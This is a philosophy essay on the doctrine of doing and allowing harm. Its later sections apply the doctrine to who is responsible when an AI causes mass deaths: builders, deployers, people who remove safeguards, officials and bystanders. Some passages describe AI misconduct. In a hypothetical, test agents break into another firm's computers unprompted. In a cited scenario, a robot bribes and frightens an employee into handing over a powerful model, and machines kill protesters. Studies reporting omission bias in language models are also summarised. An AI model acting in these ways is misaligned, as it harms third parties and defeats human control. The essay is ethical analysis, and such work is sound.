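Quinn's argument is mainly about what protects the victim. It supports the driver who lets five people drown because he could reach them only by running over the trapped man. By itself, it does not excuse someone who could have saved five people without harming anybody.

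### Woollard on imposition

Woollard's defence is meant to supply what Howard-Snyder found missing. It concerns imposition, which happens when one person's behaviour or needs intrude on what belongs to another. According to Blair, Woollard distinguishes two forms. If Dan slashes Meera's tyres, that is a causal imposition, because his behaviour affects something that belongs to her. If morality requires Meera to drive Dan to work because he needs a lift, that is a normative imposition, because she must use something that belongs to her to meet his need.

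Meera's car would not really be hers if anyone could take it apart whenever they needed the parts, or if she had to check every morning whether somebody else needed it more than she did. Woollard thinks the same is true of our bodies. If they belong to us, other people must not harm them against our will, and we must have some freedom not to use them for other people's benefit. She takes the doctrine of doing and allowing harm to consist of these two protections, a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it, so she concludes that it must be true if our bodies are our own.

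This answers Howard-Snyder because the division between doing and allowing, unlike one between the top and bottom halves of the body, now corresponds to two ways of intruding on what belongs to someone. Blair criticises Woollard's account of where the line runs, but thinks this justification is the most convincing part of her book.

A strict utilitarian can still deny that our bodies belong to us in this sense. He might say that we should control them only because people usually look after their own bodies best. Woollard argues against views like this, but her conclusion depends on a premise that her main opponents reject.

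The permission to allow harm is also limited. Meera's car would still be hers if she had to use it once to take a bleeding stranger to hospital. Woollard accepts this, and thinks a person must save a drowning child even if he breaks his arm doing so, because such emergencies are rare. She also thinks people must regularly give modest sums to those in need. Her argument justifies allowing harm only if helping would impose on a person so heavily, or so often, that it undermined his authority over his own body and belongings.

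### Kamm on what the victim loses

Kamm compares what the victim loses with what he would have had without the agent. Suppose one diver cuts another's air hose. She takes away breaths that he would have had even if she had stayed on the boat. If instead his tank is empty and she refuses to share her air, he loses only breaths that she would have given him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks a person has a stronger claim against someone to what he has independently of her present efforts than to what he can have only through them. Kamm adds that the alternative to letting someone die is interfering with the agent, in this case by making her give up some of her air.

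Kamm says that letting someone die always has these two features, but that some killings have them too. Suppose the second diver is already breathing from the first diver's tank, and the first diver can get her mouthpiece back only by fatally shoving him. He still loses only the breaths she was supplying. Kamm regards killings of this kind as morally equivalent to letting someone die, so the distinction she defends is not quite the one between killing and letting die.

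Parents are not allowed to let their baby starve, even though she would lose only what she would have had through their help. Kamm can reply that parents owe their children food, since she claims only that the two features *can* make letting someone die more acceptable. But then we have to settle who owes help to whom before we can tell what the features excuse. A critic might also ask why any of this should matter to the diver, who loses the same forty years in either case. Kamm would have to answer that his complaint depends on what he could demand of this particular woman, as well as on how much he lost.

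Her argument helps justify allowing harm if the victims could have survived only through the person's efforts and those efforts would have interfered with him. It gives him very little justification if helping would have been no trouble.

### Scheffler on responsible agency

Scheffler defended the doctrine in 2004 without saying exactly where to draw the line between doing and allowing. He argued that we could not hold one another responsible at all unless we drew some such line.

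Anyone who accepts a moral requirement accepts that he has to regulate his own conduct, which is something he does, not something he allows to happen. A man who resolves to stop lying, for example, has not kept his resolution if he goes on lying but persuades two colleagues to stop. Scheffler concluded that anyone who holds himself to moral requirements already gives special importance to what he does.

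A utilitarian might agree, and say that we should do whatever produces the best outcome, including preventing harm by other people. Scheffler thought this combination was unstable because it would require us to see ourselves and everyone else purely as instruments for producing good outcomes. But when people blame a hit-and-run driver, they think he deserves it, and do not first work out whether blaming him will do any good. So we cannot treat people as responsible and also see them as mere instruments.

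In an example from *What have I done?*, a terrorist kills his hostages because the authorities refuse to pay a ransom. The terrorist and the authorities could each have prevented the deaths, but nearly everyone sees a moral difference between killing the hostages and refusing to pay.

The main weakness of Scheffler's argument is that someone who decides not to throw a rope has also regulated his conduct. Deciding is something he does, and others can reasonably blame him for it. Bennett made a similar point against people who think a harm that would have happened without them is none of their business. He said only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem like "I had nothing to do with it". Scheffler may have shown that we have a special responsibility for what we do, but it doesn't follow that we have little responsibility for what we allow.

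His argument also doesn't seem to excuse someone whose responsibilities included preventing the harm. A night nurse who ignores an alarm cannot defend herself by saying she was responsible only for her own conduct, because answering alarms was part of her job.

In *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, Woollard also gives an indirect defence based on the limits of our attention. The argument is that we can expect people to consider only those harmful consequences of their behaviour that something makes it easy for them to notice. A woman waiting for a bus is failing to prevent thousands of deaths, but she has a good excuse because she has never heard about most of them. The argument is of little use to someone who knows exactly what will happen if he does nothing.

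### Liu's extra evil

Liu's own defence counts the evils in each case instead of ranking rights. When someone dies, there are two evils, the loss of a life and the loss of the victim's authority over that life. Killing adds a third, unjust interference with the victim. To show that the interference is an evil in itself, Liu imagines a neuroscientist who builds a device to control another person's mind. The device doesn't work and the intended victim loses nothing, but the neuroscientist has still done something wrong.

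If killing involves both evils of letting die plus a third evil, it is harder to justify. Liu avoids Draper's difficulty because he doesn't have to say that autonomy matters more than wellbeing. He also thinks consequentialists can accept the argument, since it depends only on good and bad results.

But suppose John is about to shoot a stranger and a passer-by could stop him. If she does nothing, the stranger suffers all three evils, just as if she had shot him herself. Liu replies that the passer-by still differs from John, because by standing by she keeps her freedom to choose what to do, which has moral value. The freedom to shoot people has no such value, because nobody's autonomy would be safe if autonomy included a freedom to interfere unjustly with others.

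The difference may be small, though. Liu compares killing one person with letting one person die, and leaves open whether killing one is harder to justify than letting five die. If Foot's judge frames the innocent man to stop the riot, there will be one unjust killing rather than five. The value of the judge's freedom not to intervene seems too small to outweigh the other four killings, so framing the man appears to be the better choice on Liu's count. A consequentialist may accept that result, but a deontologist needs a constraint against framing him.

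Liu's argument also gives people only a limited excuse for allowing harm. He accepts that the need to protect others can override the freedom to stand by, and refers to the widely shared view that we have a duty to help when the good at stake is considerably greater than the burden of helping. The freedom to stand by is an excuse only when that duty does not apply.

### Bennett's challenge

Bennett thought that no justification could succeed, because the distinction is trivial when properly analysed. On his account, drowning a man differs from letting him drown in how many of the movements open to the agent would have led to his death, and it is hard to see why that should matter morally. He suggested that killing seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid. A person can avoid drowning anyone by doing almost anything else, whereas a rescue may take effort. When killing and letting die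 are equally hard to avoid, and all else is equal, he saw no moral difference between them.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* replies that the number of movements might matter. If only one narrow set of movements will save the man, a duty to save him dictates what the rescuer does with her body, whereas a duty not to drown him leaves nearly all her options open. This resembles Draper's argument, so Liu's question about the lifebelt arises again.

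Quinn drew a different lesson from the case in which falling dust will set off a bomb and kill Bill if Henry keeps still. He thought Henry may keep still if that is the only way to save five people. But he thought that if the bomb has a motion detector, Henry may not save the five by moving and blowing Bill up. Bennett's account classifies the two cases the other way round. So even if Bennett's distinction is morally trivial, it may not be the distinction people care about.

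### Rachels's bathtub

The best-known attack on the doctrine, which doesn't depend on any analysis of the distinction, came from the American philosopher James Rachels in 1975. He described two men who each stand to inherit a fortune if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom intending to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones could easily lift him out, but watches him drown. Rachels thought that the two men behaved equally badly, although one killed his cousin and the other only let him die. He concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He accepted that most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, but attributed this to other factors, such as the killer's motives.

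Some critics deny that the cases are morally equal. Kamm asks us to imagine that someone could bring the boy back to life by killing the man responsible. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones, which suggests that we see some difference between them.

The philosopher Scott Hill argues that the cases also differ in the options each man had. Jones could have killed the boy or let him die, but Smith could not have merely let him die, since the boy was in no danger until Smith attacked him. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and holds him under anyway. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. A skeptic might suspect that the third man seems worse because he went out of his way to be cruel.

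Smith and Jones may differ even if nobody can see the difference. Both are so wicked that it could be hard to notice anything else about them. Richard Trammell compared this to mixing two wines with green persimmon juice. A drinker who can't tell the mixtures apart can't conclude that the wines are the same.

Kagan, himself a critic of the doctrine, raises a more fundamental objection. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters morally, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. But the mountain rescuer in the earlier example may drive past Charlie to save her two patients, while she may not push the boulder onto him. Generalizing from this pair, as Rachels does from his, would lead to the opposite conclusion. Kagan traces the mistake to what he calls the additive assumption, on which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount and the total determines whether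 an act is right. He asks why the factors should not multiply instead, or combine in some other way.

Quinn's view of the doctrine shows how this could work. Suppose, for illustration, that a reason for letting someone die counts in full, but the same reason for killing him counts for only a tenth as much. The rescuer's excellent reason is then enough to justify driving on but not pushing the boulder. Smith and Jones have no reason that counts in their favour, so the discount makes no difference to them. The doctrine can therefore be true even though Smith and Jones are equally bad.

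This is a convincing defence of the doctrine, but it does not help Jones. It also means that the boulder case alone cannot establish the doctrine. At most, the case shows that many people treat the distinction as important.

### The trolley problem

Foot thought the doctrine explained why her judge must not frame an innocent man to save five. She contrasted the judge with the driver of a runaway trolley, who can keep going and hit five people or steer onto another track and hit one. The driver may steer towards the one. Foot argued that he will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible, whereas the judge must choose between killing one person and letting five die.

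In 1986 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander next to a switch, who can either let five people die or turn the trolley and kill one. His choice is like the judge's, but most people still think that he may turn the trolley, and Foot's explanation does not account for this.

Parfit used the bystander case to argue against the doctrine, claiming that we have no reason to leave a threat on its course merely because it is heading for some people and not others. Kamm answered with a version that has five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could toss a coin to decide whether to turn the trolley. But it seems clear that he must leave it alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm concluded that even if he may turn the trolley when this kills one person and saves five, the difference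 between doing and allowing still counts against turning it.

Kamm's case answers Parfit, but it doesn't explain why the bystander may kill one person to save five when the judge may not. This is especially awkward for threshold deontologists. If killing someone is permissible only when it saves a thousand lives, five is far too few. They must either add another principle, perhaps that diverting an existing threat is easier to justify than creating a new one, or deny that the bystander may turn the trolley.

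Thomson herself later denied that the bystander may turn the trolley onto a stranger. In 2008 she gave the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. Few of us would choose that, and she argued that we are not entitled to force a stranger to make a sacrifice we would not make ourselves. It would be like stealing someone's wallet to give the money to charity. She thought turning the trolley onto the stranger was wrong even without the third option.

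William Fitzpatrick replied that we already know stealing for charity is usually wrong, whereas the trolley case is exceptional, which is why philosophers have argued about it for so long. He also thought we may sometimes sacrifice others when we would not sacrifice ourselves, because morality cannot demand that we give up our own lives, but we still have strong reason to minimize deaths. The doctrine can survive whether or not the bystander may turn the trolley. If he may not, the case is no counterexample, and if he may, the doctrine needs to be combined with another principle.

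### Whether the belief is only a bias

Some critics suspect that people believe the doctrine because of a quirk in how they think. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read about the plans in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Safe plan | Gamble | Chose safe plan | Chose gamble |
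|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

The two rows describe the same plans. If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, and both gambles give the same chances of the same results. Kahneman and Tversky explained the reversal by saying that people care more about a loss than about missing a gain of the same size. The first wording makes the survivors look like a gain, and the second makes the deaths look like a loss.

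This may seem to undermine the doctrine. Killing takes something from the victim, whereas failing to save him looks more like not giving him something. If we object more to killing only because we weigh losses more heavily than missed gains, our reaction might reverse as easily as the choice of treatment did.

Kamm replied with a case in which everybody faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for an antidote before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches the town. Another healthy person is blocking the road, and the driver will be too late unless she runs him over. All six stand to lose their lives, so the difference between losses and missed gains can't explain why it still seems wrong to kill the one. Participants in the disease experiment also didn't have to choose between killing and letting die, since all four options were plans for treating the sick.

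The philosopher Camilla Colombo is less confident than Kamm that wording never affects how we apply the distinction. She sees the distinction as a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm, reliable in ordinary cases but less so in cases that are unusual or lack detail.

The experiments by Cushman and colleagues raise a different worry. If people are more willing to say that somebody *did* a harm when they already disapprove of him, we should expect them to think doing harm is worse. The researchers did not regard their 2008 results as a special problem for the distinction, because moral judgements also influence whether people say that someone caused something or acted intentionally. A later study by David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues claimed to find a similar effect in end-of-life cases. These findings are a good reason not to rest the doctrine on cases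 where people dispute whether someone did harm or allowed it. But in clear cases, such as a man holding someone's head under water, people can see that he is doing harm without first disapproving of him.

Psychologists call the preference for harm through inaction "omission bias". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested language models for it in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, giving 22 dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the greater good. In the others, which set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models endorsed inaction more strongly than the people did. 404 Media reports that four models were tested, and the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

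A preregistered follow-up with 474 people found the same preference for inaction. It also varied the questions so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models tended to answer "no" either way, so their advice changed when only the wording had changed. The human participants did not show this tendency. According to PsyPost, the researchers also used everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts.

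These results do not hold for every model. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in the trolley problem in 41.5% of 1,000 answers, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in 99.2%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o recommended pushing him in 0% of answers and o1-mini in 40.1%. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

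The tendency to answer "no" is an error because it leads to opposite advice about the same act, depending on how the question is worded. A preference for inaction doesn't have this problem, since someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge under either wording is consistent. To call her preference a bias, one has to assume that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it, and the experiments don't show that.

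## Who does harm and who allows it when an AI kills

If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, everyone involved in an AI catastrophe has a motive to say that they only allowed it. If an AI releases a lethal pathogen, for example, the people who built the AI, sold it or left it running can all say that they killed nobody. But philosophers developed the distinction between doing and allowing harm with human agents in mind, and it isn't obvious that it applies to machines.

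### Whether a machine can do harm

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm argued in 2020 that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human agent can. Quinn's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm depends on the victim having a say over her own body, and she has no more say when a machine runs her over than when a person does. Scheffler's defence depends on how a person sees his own conduct, so it may not apply to a machine that has no experiences.

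A falling boulder can kill someone without her consent, but nobody thinks it infringes her rights. In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Woollard asks whether a driverless car is more like the boulder or a human driver. She discusses Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who think autonomous machines are more like natural disasters. They argue that acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, that these require consciousness, and that machines will lack consciousness for at least the near future. Christian List disagrees. He compares machines with corporations, which can be morally responsible without being conscious, and thinks engineers could design a machine capable of making moral judgements.

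If List is right, an AI that kills everyone could do harm in much the same sense as a person. If he is wrong, the AI has no duties and it makes no sense to blame it. Woollard thinks the constraint against doing harm should cover the AI's behaviour even then. She imagines a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road, where a pedestrian lies trapped. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it drives on, it will crush the pedestrian. The car should clearly stop. One person dies either way, so the number of deaths can't explain this. The best explanation seems to be that driving on would do harm.

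When the machine is not a moral agent, this constraint probably has to apply to people, who must not build or run machines that kill others in ways they could not justify themselves. If no person has done anything wrong, the machine's victims may just have been very unlucky, as if the wind had set a trolley rolling towards them.

Allowing harm is also harder to justify for a machine than for a person. On Woollard's account, people may often allow harm because their bodies belong to them and are not at everyone else's disposal. An empty driverless car has no such claim to its body. Its programmers have to decide how it will behave in an emergency anyway, and programming it to help need not take more work than programming it to do nothing. Woollard thinks that a society could reasonably require empty cars to prevent deaths whenever possible, as a condition of letting them on the road. Cars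 with passengers are a harder case, because helping might put the passengers at risk. If a company designs an AI to do nothing when it detects a lethal leak, the company can't defend the design by saying that the AI's time belongs to the AI. A conscious AI might have a stronger claim to its time, but that claim would hardly justify letting everyone die.

### Builders and deployers

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves find it difficult to see why designing and deploying a machine to kill someone would be less wrong than killing them oneself. That seems right, but few builders want their AI to kill anyone. The danger is more often that it will do something they never asked for.

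Quinn thought that someone can do harm through an object without moving, as when the passenger on the train lets it crush a man because he wants to arrive. Woollard takes this to require that the person controls the object and intends its harmful action, but she doubts that this is the right test. Suppose a man sees a log rolling towards his enemy and leaves it alone because he wants his enemy hurt. He intends the harm and could have stopped the log with a stone, but he only allows the harm. Now suppose a driver is too frightened to turn the wheel as her car skids towards a pedestrian. She doesn't intend harm, but she does it, because we treat the car as an extension of her body.

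Nobody is related to an AI in quite the way a driver is related to her car. Woollard thinks it may not be settled yet who, if anyone, counts as doing what an autonomous machine does, and that we may need new conventions to decide. AI companies might prefer a convention on which nobody counts as doing it. But Woollard thinks some conventions are better than others, and her hospital case counts against any that leaves the pedestrian without protection.

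The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggests that if people can still adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we should think of it as working under their supervision and hold them responsible accordingly. This would cover many deployers, such as a firm that connects an AI to its laboratory and monitors it. It is less helpful with an AI that nobody can switch off, the kind most likely to kill everyone. But losing control is a poor excuse for someone who gave it up. A lorry driver who jumps out of his cab at the top of a hill no longer controls the lorry, but he has still done harm to anyone it hits.

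### The AI's own choice

A builder might reply that the AI chose to kill, and that he no more killed anyone than a murderer's mother did. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal connection between the first person's act and the harm. Britain's highest court reasoned similarly in 2007 about Simon Kennedy, who had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. It held that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter because the man had freely chosen to inject the drug.

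An English case of 1840 had the opposite result. Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead, so she gave the baby's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and a five-year-old boy found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was still guilty of murder, because neither the nurse nor the boy knew what was in the bottle.

The builder therefore has a problem whether or not the AI is a moral agent. If it isn't, its choice is no more of a defence than the boy's. If it is, its choice might break the connection, but the comparison with Kennedy is still weak, because the man who died chose to take the heroin and the AI's victims would have made no such choice. The comparison with a murderer's mother is also weak if the builder knew what the AI would do, because a mother doesn't usually decide what her son will want. A builder who trains an AI knowing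 it will kill is more like someone who raises a child to be an assassin.

The main accounts of the distinction don't settle whether the builder does harm or allows it. In Woollard's book on doing and allowing, doing harm requires an unbroken chain of substantial facts, and there seems to be one here: the builder trains the AI, the AI decides to kill, and it releases the pathogen. But a similar chain runs from a murderer's mother to his victims, so the account needs a further rule about later agents. Even if that rule implied that the builder didn't do harm, he wouldn't merely have allowed it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland use "enabling" in a wider sense that includes giving others the means to do harm, and they regard doing so knowingly as an especially bad way of contributing to it. Their example is countries that sell arms to dictators.

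The same reasoning applies between companies. If a builder sells a lethal AI to a deployer who knows what it will do, the two share responsibility, and the builder can at least point to the deployer's free decision. If the builder hides the danger, the deployer is in the same position as the nurse.

Suppose a company is testing 1,000 AI agents, and 600 of them break into another firm's computers, although nobody told them to. The other 400 don't join in, but this difference doesn't necessarily show that each agent made its own choice. If a man let 1,000 dogs loose in a park, some of them wouldn't bite anybody, but he could hardly blame the bites on the free choice of the dogs that did.

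The company in this example both built and deployed the AI. It did not order the break-in, so it is debatable whether it did the harm or only enabled it. But unlike an outsider who noticed the attack and told no one, the company can't claim that it merely allowed the harm.

### People who remove a safeguard

Someone who removes a safeguard acts, but not directly on the victims. Philosophers call these safety-net cases, after a person who takes away the net beneath somebody who is falling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four cases that pull in different directions:

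- A man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give 10% of his income to save lives in a poor village. He phones to stop the payment.
- A doctor unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others who need it.
- A firefighter puts a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building. The man's enemy whips it away.
- An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck, and somebody pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor.

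The first two look like allowing harm and the last two like doing it.

Quinn and Bennett treat all such cases as doing harm, since the harm occurs because of something the agent did. They have to explain why the phone call doesn't seem to be a killing. Foot and Samuel Rickless treat the cases as allowing harm, and Rickless has to explain why the enemy and the gallows do seem to be killings. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that if a passer-by moved the net to save five other people, we would agree that the passer-by only let the first man die. He says the gallows is a different kind of case because the prisoner was in no danger until someone pulled the lever.

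Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* has a good answer to the point about malice. In its example, a man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. In one version he takes his own net from under the falling stranger, and in the other he takes a net that belongs to the stranger. His motive is the same in both, but only the second seems to be doing harm. Guns give a more general reason to doubt that removing a barrier is always allowing harm. As the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet by removing something that was holding a part back.

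Jeff McMahan and Woollard think that removing a safety net is sometimes doing harm and sometimes allowing it. For McMahan, it counts as allowing harm only if the person removing the protection also provided it, and the protection either needs his continued effort or has not yet begun to work. Woollard gives great weight to whether the barrier belongs to the victim.

Three people who had no part in building a dangerous AI might each remove a safeguard against it:

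- A minister repeals a law that has been keeping the AI offline until it passes a safety test. The law was working and needed no further effort to stay in force, so on McMahan's test he does harm.
- A volunteer has been checking the AI's output by hand every night, and stops. She provided the protection and it needed her effort, so she allows harm.
- A charity installed an emergency cut-off that nobody has yet had to use, and takes it away again. The device was the charity's own and had not begun to work, so this also comes out as allowing.

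The third verdict is uncomfortable, because an emergency device does nothing until there is an emergency. If the charity removed the device only to save on maintenance, knowing that the AI would then kill everyone, many people would say the charity had done more than let them die. Woollard reports a similar reaction to a man who removes his own net while someone is falling towards it, merely to protect the frame from heat damage. She still thinks he allows the harm rather than doing it, and attributes the reaction to the separate distinction between action and inaction.

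McMahan's test should not be applied to a company that switches off the monitor on its own AI. The test suits cases where someone removes protection he was providing against a danger he didn't create, such as a fire. It might seem to imply that the company only stops helping, because the company owns the monitor and has to maintain it. But a man who opens his tiger's cage isn't withdrawing aid from the neighbours, even though he paid for the cage and maintained it.

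The fourth approach puts safety-net cases in a separate category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the victims needed resources that did not belong to the agent. An official who orders a technician away from the power switch would be an example, since the official does not personally own the switch. Timothy Hall calls it denying people resources, and thinks its morality depends largely on who has a right to the resource.

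Barry and Øverland say that a person who enables harm does something relevant to it, but no complete causal process connects her action to the harm. They propose that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. In an invented example, a woman who must give up £100,000 to avoid doing a certain harm might have to give up £30,000 to avoid enabling it and £5,000 to avoid allowing it. Their proposal only ranks these demands, and all three amounts would rise steeply if the harm were the death of everyone.

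Some experimental evidence supports a third category, enabling harm. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), observe that moral philosophers have usually treated doing and allowing as the only options, while psychologists who study causal judgement distinguish enabling from causing. They tested how people classify and judge the removal of a barrier, and concluded that people treat it as distinct from both doing and allowing. This finding helps describe common-sense morality, but it doesn't show that common sense is correct, and a defender of Foot could say that people were reacting to the difference between action and inaction.

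### A builder who can still switch the system off

Suppose a builder switched on an AI last month and learns today that it will kill everyone tomorrow. She can still switch it off. If she doesn't, she might say that, whatever she did last month, she is only allowing harm now.

Philosophers have discussed a similar case, known as Poisoner. This morning a woman put poison in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him. Nathan Hanna points out that by keeping quiet she would be allowing herself to have done harm. She would be failing to stop her earlier act from becoming a killing, but keeping quiet would not itself be killing him.

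Hanna thinks the woman's silence falls somewhere between doing and allowing harm. If she has time either to warn the man or to save five strangers from drowning, she should warn him, whereas if she were merely choosing between letting one person die and letting five die, she should save the five. So her silence is worse than ordinary cases of allowing harm. But suppose five people are about to drink from the teapot, and she can reach them only by driving over someone lying unconscious on a mountain road. She may not do that. If allowing herself to have killed were as bad as killing, she would be choosing between killing five people and killing one, and it would be right to drive on.

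Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can justify this middle position. Its defenders have to say that what a person does now matters more than what she did earlier, and that her own earlier killings matter more to her than killings by other people. He sees no reason to accept the first claim, and says the second has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence". His criticism would be fair if the poisoner cared only about keeping her own record clean. But the tea drinker has a complaint against her that he doesn't have against anyone else who might have warned him. If a jam maker discovers glass in the jars she sold last week, her customers can insist that she ring the shops, even if she loses a day's work. They could ask her neighbour to help, but not for the same reason.

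Charlotte Unruh argued in 2021 that these cases are less contrived than they may sound. She placed them in a larger group in which someone contributes to a harm in more than one way, and said such cases are common when our behaviour affects future generations. Her example is deciding whether to limit the climate change that our past emissions will cause. AI companies are in a similar position, because they keep running, updating and selling systems they released earlier. If a company learns that its agents are breaking into another firm's computers and leaves the agents running, it can't claim to be a bystander to whatever they do next.

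Sarah McGrath's view is even less favourable to the builder. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2003 that some behaviour involves both doing and allowing harm, and such behaviour would not count as allowing for moral purposes. If we consider all the builder's behaviour from last month to tomorrow, she has done harm, and also failing to stop it does not excuse her.

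A chief executive who took over yesterday has a better case, since she didn't start the AI. But if companies can be agents, as List thinks, her company did start it, and she is the person who can now give the warning on its behalf.

### Someone else would have built it

Franz did the torturing rather than merely allowing it, even though Hans was ready to take over. In the same way, builders who do harm are not merely allowing it, even if, as they often say, a rival would have built the same system had they refused.

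Suppose that five companies could build the lethal AI and each would do so if the others held back. Whichever company builds it can say that another would have built it anyway. If that were enough to show that the company merely allowed the deaths, then nobody would have killed the 8.2 billion people who died, even though a company deliberately launched the AI that caused their deaths. Each company's excuse would also get stronger as more companies became willing to build the AI.

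The builder might accept that he does harm and argue only that it made no difference to the victims. To show this, he would have to rule out several possibilities. If his rival would have needed another six months, he took half a year of life from each of 8.2 billion people, about 4.1 billion years in total. He may also have made his rivals hurry, and a public refusal might have persuaded one of them, or a government, to stop. A builder who says he will be more careful than his rivals is making a different argument, about reducing risk, which doesn't deny that the AI would be his doing.

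An engineer can make the same plea, because her employer would have hired someone else to write her code. But when a firing squad of ten shoots a prisoner and any one of the bullets would have killed him, no soldier can say he merely let the prisoner die.

### Extinction that nobody intends

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible omnicides by who, if anyone, intends to kill. It has five categories: unintentional omnicide, and intentional omnicide by states, by institutions, by individuals and by an AI. It counts an omnicide as intentional even if the killers meant only some people to die. In its example of an institution, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen and plans to bargain with a vaccine it has kept for its own staff. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies.

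Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, divide the risks differently. Following Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they distinguish accidents, in which an AI behaves in ways nobody intended, from misuse and from structural risks, which arise from how AI changes the world around it. Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario is mostly structural. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all paid work and come to outnumber human voters. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels, food runs short, and in some places pollution reaches levels toxic to people but harmless to machines. The machines kill the people who protest violently, and most of the others starve.

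A driver who hits a cyclist he didn't see does harm rather than merely allowing it, even though he didn't intend to kill. The polluters in this story also do harm, and so do the machines that kill the protesters, if machines can do harm at all. The starvation is harder to classify because it depends on who owned the land. If the fields belonged to the people who lived off them, then covering them with panels takes away the victims' own protection against hunger, which Woollard would probably count as doing harm. If the new owners bought the land fairly and then refused to grow food on it, they look more like Kagan's king, who lets his brother starve.

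Many people also helped bring this about, including the legislators who gave robots rights and the farmers who sold their farms. Most of them did something, so they can't all say they merely allowed it. But few could have known where it would lead, and each contributed very little. Their ignorance excuses them much better than the distinction between doing and allowing does.

### Officials, employees and the public

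An official who leaves the AI running but had no part in creating the danger allows harm. This changes if he funded the AI, approved its release, or stops other people from shutting it down.

Some employees of an AI company may do harm, while others only allow it. An engineer who knowingly helps to build a lethal AI does harm together with her colleagues, while an accountant who learns of the danger and keeps quiet is much closer to a bystander. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario about an AI that intends to kill, a robot brings an employee of an AI company a bag of cash and frightens him slightly, and he hands over a copy of the company's most powerful system. He didn't build the system and wants nobody dead, but he has given the AI the means to kill. The threat may reduce his blame without making what he did an omission.

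If an AI killed everyone, most members of the public would at most have allowed it. Someone who invested in the company that built the AI, knowing what it was building, or who campaigned to repeal the law that restrained the company, would have contributed a little more.

The table assumes that the AI does kill everyone and that the people in it know that it will.

| Role | Conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
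| Builder | Sets the AI running | Does harm; if the AI is a moral agent, perhaps only enables it |
| Builder | Learns of the danger later and leaves the AI on | Has already done harm; leaving it on is worse than merely allowing |
| Deployer | Puts the AI to work | Does harm, with the same doubt if the AI is a moral agent |
| Remover of a safeguard | Disables the safeguard on their own AI | Does harm |
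| Remover of a safeguard | Removes protection against someone else's AI | Disputed; hardest to call allowing if others provided the protection and it was working |
| Official | Leaves the AI running | Allows harm |
| Official | Stops others from shutting it down | Prevents a rescue, which Hanser would probably call worse than allowing |
| Employee | Helps to build the AI | Does harm jointly with others |
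| Employee | Knows of the danger and keeps quiet | Allows harm |
| Member of the public | Does nothing | Allows harm |

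## Whether someone who could stop an AI may stand by

The official in the opening case has a better claim than most to the excuse of merely allowing harm, because he built nothing, approved nothing and removed no safeguard. He could put his defence like this:

1. If he does nothing, he only allows the deaths.
2. A person may allow deaths if preventing them would cost enough.
3. Preventing these deaths would cost enough.

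Even if someone who leaves an AI running only allows the deaths it causes, the sacrifice needed to stop it might not excuse him. Nearly everyone thinks a man may let a stranger drown if he would drown trying to save him. But a sacrifice too great to require for one life might not be too great to require for eight billion.

### The duty of rescue

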